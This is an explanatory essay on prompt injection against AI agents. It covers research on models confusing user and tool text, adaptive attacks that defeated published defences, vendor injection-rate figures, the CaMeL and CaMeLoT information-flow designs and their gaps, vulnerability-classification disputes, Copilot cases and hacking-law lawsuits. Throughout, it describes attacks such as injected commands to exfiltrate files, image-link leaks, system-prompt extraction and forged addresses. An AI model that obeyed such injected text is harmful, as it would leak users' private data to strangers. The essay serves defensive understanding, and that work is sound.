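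The next test resembled a prompt injection. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages under the tool label, as if they had come from a web page. They tested four open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B). Depending on the model, the probe still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%. It gave the tool role 9% to 20%, so the label had only a small effect.

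A related weakness affects system messages, which are instructions from the company running a chatbot. The further a passage was from the start of the text, the less the model represented it as a system message, and inserting system labels made no difference. This may be why models become less likely to follow long system prompts.

### What the correlation proves

To test whether the probe's readings were related to behaviour, Ye and colleagues wrote one command telling an agent to send a private file to an outside server, and 212 templates to put around it. Some templates stated that the command came from the user. The researchers hid the combined texts in web pages the agent had to summarise, and measured how strongly the model represented the command itself as user text, excluding the template's words.

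They made 1,000 attempts and sorted them by this measurement. The agent sent the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest readings, and the rate rose almost steadily to 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% of readings.

The wording of the command never changed, so it can't explain the difference. The reading is also available before the model produces any of its answer, so it is a real prediction of what the model will do. But the researchers changed the text around the command rather than changing the model's internal numbers directly, so a template might raise the user reading and, separately, make the command clearer or harder to ignore. Higher readings went with higher success even among templates that named the same source, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A more direct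 test would change the internal numbers, leave the text alone, and see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

The result shows that style and labels affect the model's activations in overlapping ways. The model could still keep a separate record of the label that this probe doesn't read, and make little use of it. That would be better for developers, because training might teach the model to use information it already has.

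The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial product. Outsiders can't run such probes on models whose weights are secret. The finding explains well why several open models obey injected text, but it may not explain why the newest commercial ones do.

### Recognising a source or remembering an attack

A model can resist an injected command for two different reasons. For example, a web page may contain a hidden line telling an agent to upload a file of passwords. The agent may ignore the line because it recognises that the line came from a web page, and it doesn't take instructions from web pages. Or it may refuse because it saw many requests for password files in training, all of them attacks, and this one resembles them.

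Both agents get a perfect score on a test made of familiar attacks. Only the first would also ignore a hidden instruction unlike anything in its training, such as one to move a meeting or change a delivery address. The second might also refuse to upload that file when its user has a good reason to ask for it. If the agent can't tell its user's instructions from text on the page, it can become safer only by growing more suspicious of all instructions, including its user's.

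Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injected commands mostly by recognizing attacks they remember. In their tests of OpenAI models, an ordinary injected command to upload secrets worked at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Their own attack, which imitates a model's private reasoning, worked more than half the time on every model.

The same weakness shows up when attackers can adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most against prompt injection and the rest against jailbreaks. The defences added instructions to the prompt, trained the model on examples of attacks, filtered suspicious text, or used a hidden check that an injection was supposed to trigger. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed collections of attacks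 or automated searches that took no account of the defence.

Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to the defences. Their programs generated attacks, scored the results, kept the most promising versions and tried again. They also held a contest with over 500 participants. Under these attacks, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in all of them.

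These conditions favoured the attacker. The programs had plenty of computing power, and against some filters they also received the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. The 100% figure is for the participants as a group, so it doesn't show how long one person would need. Still, security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, and the participants often knew little about the systems they broke. Nasr and colleagues think filters remain useful for stopping careless attackers.

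Many of the successful attacks on specially trained models imitated a message from the system. Role confusion would predict this, although the researchers did not measure how the models represented the text.

### Injection rates in 2026

Companies now publish figures for their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from its public attack contests. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover programming, using tools and operating a computer through its screen. A paper on one of the contests (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes.

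Those attacks are a fixed set. Anthropic also reports results against an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 programming scenarios and then ran on the same 40, with 200 attempts at each. The table shows both sets of results, with the models' reasoning turned on. The detectors in the last two columns check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Fixed attacks, one attempt | Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | Trained attacker, successful attempts | Trained attacker, with detectors | Scenarios broken despite detectors |
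|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |

The trained attacker broke Opus 5 in nine attempts out of ten, even though the low rates in the second column suggest that the problem is nearly solved. Anthropic reasonably regards this attacker as a stress test, since a real one could not usually practise on the target or make 200 attempts unnoticed. Still, the result shows that the low rates depend as much on which attacks were tested as on the model.

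The detectors cut the rate for Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt got through fell only from 38 to 36. The detectors therefore do little to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

In the trained attacker's test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came from replies written by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a separate safety classifier suspects that it involves dangerous cyber activity, which happened to about 64% of the requests in this test. The safeguard against cyber misuse therefore exposed users to a model that was worse at resisting injected text. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but this may overstate its resistance, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like attacks.

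Attacks succeeded less often in other settings. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, a trained attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. In web browsing, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without safeguards and none with them. The browsing attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so this test doesn't show how well attacks developed against the newer model would work.

Comparing companies is harder. On the fixed benchmark, the best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one type of connection to other services. Anthropic has released a newer model since these tests, Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

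### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, this formula predicts 38% success after ten attempts and over 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

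The formula's estimate is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100, probably because attempts are not independent. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, however often the attacker tries. A low success rate for one attempt therefore doesn't mean that every system will eventually be compromised, or that most systems are safe.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in one restricted programming environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, the same kind of attack had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards.

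An attacker can also target many people instead of repeatedly trying one. Anthropic points out that someone can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, the email would compromise, on average, one of the thousand assistants that read it, which may be enough for a criminal who wants any employee's password.

### A plan written before the mail is opened

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a design based on the assumption that a model reading untrusted text may obey it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

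The design builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models. One, here called the planner, receives the user's request and chooses what to do, but never processes untrusted text. The other, the reader, processes emails and web pages but has no tools. A program called an interpreter connects them and carries out the actions.

Suppose a user writes: "Find Bob's email address in the general channel and tell him the meeting is at 3pm." The planner turns this into a short program before anyone has opened the channel. Adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues, it looks like this:

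```python
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_email(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Now suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel telling AI assistants to forward the user's private mail. The reader may try to obey, but it can only return a value, which the interpreter expects to be an email address and stores as `address`. The message never reaches the planner. The program has no step that opens the user's mailbox, and nothing in the channel can add one.

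Dividing the work between two models does not stop a cleverer stranger, who would leave the program alone and post a false address for Bob. The reader model returns that address, and every step runs as planned, but the message goes to the wrong person.

CaMeL's answer is to attach tags to every value, which Debenedetti and colleagues call capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a piece of ordinary code that looks at the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call. Here is the whole request, with what the stranger can influence at each step:

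| Step | Carried out by | What a malicious message can change |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Planner, from the user's request | Nothing |
| Fetch the messages | Interpreter | The text that comes back |
| Find Bob's address | Reader, without tools | The address |
| Check where the address came from | Interpreter, using the tags | Nothing, if the tags and policy are correct |
| Send the email | Interpreter, if the check allows it | Nothing further |

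A value derived from other values inherits their tags. The version by Nikolaou and colleagues ranks origins from most to least trusted and gives each new value the lowest rank among the values used to make it. The text "Meeting at 3pm" is trusted because it comes from the user's request. If the program added a sentence from the channel to it, the whole message would become untrusted.

If the policy allows email only to trusted addresses, the interpreter blocks the message to the false Bob. It also blocks the message to the real Bob, because his address comes from the same channel and has the same tag. A looser policy would let both messages through, since the interpreter tracks where a value came from but not whether it is true. To email the real Bob safely, the program would have to look him up in the user's own address book, or the application could ask the user to confirm the address.

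Tags that record permitted readers also help prevent data theft. If a document is meant only for employees, a policy can stop the system from sending anything derived from it to an outside address, whatever injected text led the model to write. The compiler in Hardy's story had no way to indicate whose authority it was using, and CaMeL's tags give the interpreter some of that missing information.

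### The guarantee and its assumptions

This design does not depend on predicting the wording of an attack. The planner has not received the attacker's text, so no phrasing can make it write a different program. Nasr and colleagues broke other defences but did not test CaMeL. Five of those researchers had also worked on CaMeL.

The strongest form of such a guarantee is called noninterference. Roughly, it requires that changing the untrusted text cannot affect anything on the trusted side. Since models pick words at random, this means that the change cannot alter the probability of any trusted result. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for a small formal language for describing agents. In one example, a CaMeL-style agent takes the sender's address from an email and then sends a message. The injected text could not alter the subject or body of that message, and the agent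 sent the right one.

The theorem applies to programs in that language, but the actual CaMeL software does not fully satisfy it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, lists three gaps that remain in the extended version.

The plan itself may let an attacker choose between actions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a contract if a client accepts an offer and a reminder otherwise. The client's email then determines which one the assistant sends, so someone who can forge that email can get the contract sent. The attacker can't add a third action, but being able to choose between two legitimate ones may be enough.

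Tags can also be wrong when a value depends on untrusted text indirectly. Consider this fragment:

```python
urgent = False
if mentions_deadline(email):
    urgent = True
```

When the email mentions no deadline, the last line never runs, so `urgent` stays false and keeps its trusted tag. But a stranger determined that value by leaving a deadline out of the email, and a later step that accepts only trusted values would still accept it.

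The third gap arises because CaMeL can try again after a policy blocks a step, and whether an attempt fails may depend on private data. An observer who sees only success or failure learns at most one bit each time, but 20 observations could in principle distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to identify a six-digit code. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* credits Garby and colleagues with finding both this leak and the faulty tags. Programmers can repair the tags, but a plan that depends on the content of an email will always give the sender some influence.

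CaMeL also treats the user's prompt, the system prompt and the results of some tools as safe. It would not stop the attack Samoilenko demonstrated in 2023, in which a website added instructions to text that visitors copied, because the user would paste those instructions into the trusted prompt. Someone also has to write the policies and decide which tools to trust. If a company marks its shared calendar as trusted but strangers can send invitations to it, CaMeL will tag the strangers' text as trusted.

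The interpreter can only check actions that pass through it. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent the data out by loading an image in Copilot's answer. An application built on CaMeL would have to check image links before displaying them, just as it checks emails before sending them. The design also doesn't protect the content of an ordinary answer. If a user asks for a summary of a misleading web page, the user gets a false summary, and policies about tools can't prevent that.

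Writing the plan in advance also works better for some requests than others. "Send Bob the time of the meeting" is easier to plan than "Do the things on the list that Bob emailed me", because the second requires the planner to know the contents of an email it must not read. An assistant could let the model that reads the email choose from a few harmless actions, but making those actions more useful would also give a stranger's email more control over what the assistant does.

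### Later versions

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. Without tags, text from a web page could reach a second agent looking like a message from a trusted agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the system to handle this case. The extended system keeps to its planned sequence of steps and applies the security policy across all the agents. The paper proves both properties, though they are weaker than noninterference because of the gaps above.

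Microsoft has a related design called FIDES. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it also controls where information may flow and uses fixed rules to block indirect prompt injection instead of relying on a model to spot an attack.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness in CaMeL, which checks each action only when it is about to happen. In their example, an assistant in a company's security centre may disconnect a computer from the network only after someone has approved it. If the planner leaves out the approval request, CaMeL detects this only at the last step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. Earlier steps may also have made changes that someone now has to undo.

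Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. It turns the program into a map of every state it could reach, and uses an existing tool for verifying such maps to look for a path that breaks a rule. The rule about Bob's address would be

$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{send email} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

where **A** means "on every path" and **G** means "at every point". The path through the three-line program breaks this rule, since the address comes from the reader. CaMeLoT describes the faulty path to the planner in words, and the planner writes a new program. This continues until a program passes or the allowed number of repairs runs out, all without opening the channel or calling a tool.

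CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order and completion that CaMeL has no natural way to express. For example, a rule can require the assistant to close every incident report it opens, or pass it to a human team, before finishing. Rules that depend on actual values, such as whether a particular person may read a document, still can't be checked until the program runs.

The advance check can't determine when a loop will end, so it assumes that any loop might stop or continue after each round. As a result, it sometimes rejects a safe program, which makes the system less useful but is the safer kind of error. A more serious concern is that the rules themselves may be wrong. CaMeLoT can use a language model to translate plain-English requirements into logic, and a second step rejects rules that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. But a well-formed rule can still misstate the requirement,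 and the verification tool would then prove that the program obeys a rule nobody intended.

The models inside these systems can remain as easy to fool as the ones Ye and colleagues measured, and David C doubts that developers can ever remove prompt injection completely. A deceived model can still supply a wrong address, but whether the email goes out then depends on a policy that a programmer can read, test and correct.

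## The dispute over what to call a vulnerability

CaMeL limits what a fooled model can do but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. Security specialists disagree about whether the vulnerability is that a model can be fooled or that the system around it lacks such limits. The answer matters in practice because companies pay outside researchers to report vulnerabilities and list the important ones in public catalogues.

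### One assistant, three ways to lose a summary

In November 2025, two friends who work in security had this argument in public. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker imagines an assistant that answers questions about a user's email. A stranger emails the user instructions for the assistant to end its next summary with an image link that sends the summary to the stranger, as in the early attacks on ChatGPT.

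Thacker then changes how the attack ends. In the second version, the assistant emails the summary to the stranger. In the third, it fetches a web page and puts the summary in the address. The injected text is almost the same each time, but the repairs are different. A developer can block outside pictures in the first version, ask the user before sending an email in the second, and let the assistant open only web addresses the user supplied in the third. Thacker concludes that prompt injection is usually just how the attack is delivered, and estimates that in about 95% of cases the vulnerability is what the application lets the model do afterwards.

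Thacker earns money from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for such reports, and says that lumping the three bugs together has cost him some of it. A company that files all three under "prompt injection" may reject the second and third as duplicates. The CVE Program's rules support him on this point, since they advise separate entries for faults that developers can fix independently. For example, a fix that stops an assistant from loading pictures doesn't stop it from sending email.

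Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replied that prompt injection is a vulnerability, and compared the model to a pope who has to walk through crowds. The pope's closeness to thousands of strangers is a vulnerability even though the job requires it, and calling it a vulnerability encourages people to look for alternatives, such as a body double. For language models, Miessler suggested looking into signed instructions, or hardware that separates instructions from data.

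David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre two weeks later, also calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, but thinks developers should stop expecting it to be fixed. He describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In his view, developers should assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can reach, and should restrict those tools with ordinary code.

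For the email assistant, Thacker would block the pictures, then look for the next way to get data out and report it as a new bug. Miessler's argument is compatible with the same repairs, but he would still list the injection itself as an open risk after all three were in place. David C would start with the design. He recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads someone's text has only that person's privileges. A stranger has no right to read the user's inbox, so an assistant handling a stranger's email would lose access to the other messages, which would prevent all three thefts.

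The rule would stop an assistant from reading twenty people's emails together and describing what they have in common. The developer could have a model summarise each email separately and let ordinary code join the results, but the user would get a less useful summary. David C also advises logging the assistant's tool calls, since attackers often need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal the attack. If the remaining risk is too high, he would not use a model for the task.

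### How far the comparison with SQL goes

Miessler's main argument is that prompt injection should be treated consistently with SQL injection. The catalogue of software weaknesses lists SQL injection as CWE-89, and nobody dismisses it as just a way of delivering attacks. He argues that both have the same cause, which is that a system confuses a user's data with commands.

But the comparison also supports Thacker. In the bank example, both the fault and the repair were in the website, not the database. By the same reasoning, the fault in an email assistant is in the application that pastes strangers' messages into a prompt and then trusts the result.

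The comparison with SQL injection does not extend to the fix, because models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Miessler concedes this in his notes and considers prompt injection much worse for that reason. He adds that OpenAI's Sam Altman told him a solution would need a fundamental advance in computer science.

David C objects to treating prompt injection like SQL injection. A parameterised query works by preserving the distinction a database engine already makes between commands and data, but a model makes no such distinction. He worries that a developer who has SQL injection in mind may buy a product that claims to stop prompt injection and consider the problem solved. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from applications built on models.

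The lack of a complete fix doesn't settle whether prompt injection should be called a vulnerability. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that successful prompts "are not vulnerabilities to be patched", because a new one often appears on the day a vendor blocks the old one. It recommends treating them like malware, which researchers share publicly as soon as possible instead of reporting each variant to Microsoft or Apple. However, the CVE Program's rules call for members to list vulnerabilities whether or not a fix is available.

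The malware comparison works well for the wording of an attack, since blocking one sentence protects almost nobody. But applying it to all of EchoLeak would have been a mistake, because Microsoft could close the route through Teams, and publishing that route before the fix would have given criminals a working attack. The essay allows for such cases by reserving private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's design.

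### When the model's answer is the harm

In Thacker's remaining 5% of cases, there is no second flaw to fix. He gives the example of a model that reads a company's security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs could add text that makes the model ignore a real break-in. Blocking images or requiring approval for emails wouldn't prevent this. A person could check every log entry, but then the company wouldn't need the model. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is itself the vulnerability in these cases.

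David C's recruitment example belongs in the same group. The candidate wants a false approval, so the hidden line doesn't have to send data anywhere. Thacker doesn't explain how he arrived at 5%. The share will presumably grow as companies let models make more decisions.

Even when there is a tool to restrict, restricting it may not be enough. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorisation and criticises both usual responses. It argues that filtering malicious text doesn't address the cause if the model's authority stays unlimited, and that limiting authority addresses only part of the cause unless the system also tracks who influenced the model. The CaMeL example shows why tracking matters, because the assistant had permission to send the email and the harm came from a stranger supplying a false address for Bob.

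Thacker is right about how to report and repair most of the known bugs, but the underlying weakness remains after the repairs, as Miessler argues. Part of their disagreement is about what the word "vulnerability" is for. Miessler agrees that a bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because a bounty programme exists to find urgent faults. But he uses the word as a risk manager would, for anything that increases the danger to a system.

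### How the catalogues classify it

The CWE catalogue lists types of weakness, while CVE entries cover individual vulnerabilities in particular products.

MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers applications that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's instructions. It classifies this weakness under command injection, as Miessler would, but describes "prompt injection" as a term for an attack, which is closer to Thacker's view. A note adds that indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause and need a separate entry.

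This makes the category hard to apply. GCVE's *CWE-1427* page lists a flaw in the code-hosting product GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue. But Microsoft filed the settings flaw in GitHub Copilot under ordinary command injection, although that attack also began with injected text. A count of CWE-1427 entries will therefore miss some of the best-known prompt injection attacks.

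The entry's advice is also uneven. In one example, a chatbot explains the difference between two catalogue entries. A user types an entry number followed by a request for a pirate poem, and the chatbot supplies both. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, which works because entry numbers have a fixed format, unlike emails. MITRE nevertheless rates removing misleading input as highly effective in general, while David C warns that attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues broke most of the filters they tried, which suggests that he is right.

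The CVE Program has a general software rule that bears directly on the dispute. It covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product. If there is a secure way to use the other product, each product that fails to do so gets its own CVE entry. If there is no secure way, they all share a single entry. On Thacker's view, each careless application would get its own entry, while on the view that no application can use a model safely, there would be one entry for the model.

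In practice, CVE entries are assigned to applications, as they were for EchoLeak and GitLab. According to the CVE Board's minutes (2025), the programme's AI working group found that most problems arise in applications rather than models. NVIDIA likewise argues that a CVE entry for an individual model usually has the wrong scope. Assigning entries to applications is sensible because the catalogue's readers mainly want to know which product to update, but it leaves a model's general tendency to follow injected text without an entry of its own.

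David C reports that OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language-model applications should consider. That ranking doesn't establish whether a particular report describes a vulnerability. An early version of OWASP's list defined prompt injection broadly enough to include "bypassing filters", which would cover most jailbreaks.

Companies define vulnerabilities more narrowly. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its policy on CVE entries, and asks people to report them through separate safety channels. An injection that exposes private data could still qualify, because the policy covers flaws that compromise the confidentiality of OpenAI's systems and data. But OpenAI generally doesn't request CVE entries for faults on its own servers, whereas Microsoft published one for EchoLeak even though its customers had nothing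 to install. A similar flaw in ChatGPT might never appear in the CVE catalogue, so the number of entries is a poor way to compare the two companies' security.

Some researchers prefer a broader word than "vulnerability". *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour outside the intended purpose, so that people can report problems such as bias that don't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability. Glitch tokens would also count as flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares a jailbreak to exploiting a vulnerability and calls for a standard way to score severity. Such a score would help a company rank a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions above one that produces insults, whether or not the company calls them vulnerabilities.

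### Microsoft rejects four reports

In January 2026, Microsoft and the engineer John Russell disagreed over whether four issues he reported in Microsoft Copilot were vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne, he reported that direct and indirect prompt injection could expose Copilot's system prompt. HackingPassion adds that he got past the restrictions on file uploads and ran commands in Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft closed the cases because the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

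The test for a vulnerability is whether the attacker gained anything they had no right to. A user who extracts the system prompt learns how Microsoft instructs its product. This may embarrass Microsoft or help someone write better attacks, but it exposes no other user's data. If the prompt contained a password, extracting it would be a real loss of confidentiality. In MITRE's example, a joke-telling chatbot reveals a secret token from its instructions. MITRE recommends keeping secrets out of prompts.

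The commands are similar. Running a command inside a sandbox does not break a security boundary unless the command can reach Microsoft's other systems or another customer's files. Neither account of Russell's reports mentions such an escape.

The upload restriction is harder to judge. Russell used base64, a standard way of writing any file as letters and digits, so a check on file types may detect only text. If Microsoft meant the check to be a rough filter, the CVE Program would usually not count a bypass as a vulnerability. The bypass matters more if other parts of Copilot rely on the check to keep dangerous files out.

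A week after Russell's disclosure, Microsoft patched another Copilot attack, called Reprompt. The victim clicked a link, and the attacker's server then sent Copilot a series of questions, each based on the previous answer. HackingPassion reports that the attack could reveal the victim's location, recent files and past conversations, and continued after the victim closed Copilot. The Cloud Security Alliance confirms the patch and says the attack did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

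Both cases involved prompts that made Copilot do something Microsoft had not intended, but in Reprompt a stranger obtained someone else's data. If the accounts of Russell's reports are complete, Microsoft had good grounds for treating the two cases differently, though it was judging its own product. Under the CVE Program's rules, when a report is already public and the vendor declines to list it, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to make its own decision.

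The vendor's refusal to accept a report from the security company Tenable is more doubtful. The report, *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, describes instructions that reach the model through a file's name. The vendor replied that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project, should prevent it. That makes the user responsible, but a programmer may trust a project enough to open it without expecting the assistant to follow instructions in a file's name.

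### Whether a deceptive prompt is unauthorised access

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), raises the same problem in legal terms. It forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. A separate provision covers sending code or commands to damage a computer on purpose. Victims can sue, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

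In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had searched a police database to sell the information. The officer was allowed to use the database, so searching it for an improper purpose did not violate the law. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. People exceed their access only when they enter files, folders or other areas of the computer that are closed to them.

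It is hard to say where the gates are in a chatbot, because its users have permission to type whatever they like. If a user gets it to print its system prompt, a court could say that the user entered a closed area, since the operator never meant to show that text, or that the user never left the chat window and the chatbot answered. The same problem arises with the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, in which researchers asked it to repeat an ordinary word and received a stranger's contact details.

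Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, see a reasonable case that both direct and indirect prompt injection violate the law, even when a researcher does it in good faith. They also see room for narrower readings, because Congress did not have language models in mind when it wrote the law. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, also concludes that some forms of prompt injection may break federal law.

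*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) disagrees about jailbreaks. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a password-cracking tool but provides an example when the user tells it to answer as the teacher of a cybersecurity class. The user has only worded the request in a way that the model answers, without stealing a password or breaking through any restriction in the code. This argument is convincing for jailbreaks, where the user receives newly written text, but less so when the prompt retrieves stored data that belongs to someone else.

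OpenAI has called prompt manipulation hacking when it suited the company. In a copyright case, as Albert and colleagues describe, it told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. Under its later CVE policy, getting round a model's rules is not a security vulnerability. Although the court claim concerned a contract and the policy concerns a catalogue of vulnerabilities, together they show that calling something a hack does little to settle whether it involves a security vulnerability.

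Security engineers have the least trouble calling indirect injection a breach, but it is one of the hardest attacks to classify as unauthorised access in law. In EchoLeak, anyone was allowed to send the email, and Copilot was allowed to read the employee's files. *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that, on a strict reading of *Van Buren*, such an attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access. That reading seems too strict, because it would also excuse SQL injection, where the website is allowed to query its own database. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom the article cites, considers SQL injection unauthorised because it violates the accepted ways of getting information from a server. A court could reason the same way about a hidden instruction in an email.

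Researchers who test models face some legal risk. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research, but it could reverse that policy, and the policy doesn't stop companies from suing. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) says that how anti-fraud law applies to attacks on AI is a significant open question, and that companies can also bring other claims, such as breach of contract.

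### OpenEvidence and Pathway Medical

One lawsuit might have answered the question. OpenEvidence and Pathway Medical both make chatbots that answer doctors' questions. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused Pathway and its chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, of violating the CFAA, among other laws. OpenEvidence said they had used dozens of prompt injections to try to get its system prompt, and called prompt injection a type of cyberattack.

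Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) says the case concerns only a single 15-minute chat on a public website. It argues that the CFAA doesn't apply to a site that anyone can use without logging in, and that the law requires the defendant to have obtained information. According to Pathway, the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. OpenEvidence claimed at least $5,000 in costs for blocking Pathway's accounts, but Pathway argues that the law covers only technical harm, such as damaged files or interrupted service.

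The argument that Mullie obtained nothing is a good defence under that part of the law, but it doesn't address the harder question of what would have followed if the chatbot had printed its instructions. Besides the prompts, OpenEvidence had a more conventional complaint. It asks American doctors for their official identification number, and it alleged that Mullie, a Canadian doctor, entered an invalid one to get an account. A registration check looks much more like a gate than a chatbot's refusal to answer does. Pathway responded that visitors could use the chatbot without an account, and that an OpenEvidence engineer had posed as a doctor on Pathway's own service.

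Pathway also cited a 2024 report by the US Copyright Office on a different law, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. According to Pathway, the Office concluded that deceptive prompts don't count as breaking a lock because they are technically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. That finding doesn't bind a court deciding a CFAA claim, but it resembles David C's point that a model receives instructions and data in the same form.

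The case ended without resolving the question. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025, after the medical network Doximity bought Pathway. OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in a separate suit against Doximity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, within days.

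The Doximity suit also includes a CFAA claim. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports the allegation that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors to get the chatbot to reveal proprietary code. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) records that in September 2025 Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case, and that two months later OpenEvidence's rivals accused it of using the courts for "deceit, harassment and defamation". A ruling could clarify what a person may type into a competitor's chatbot, but it might not address cases where a stranger's email takes over someone else's assistant.
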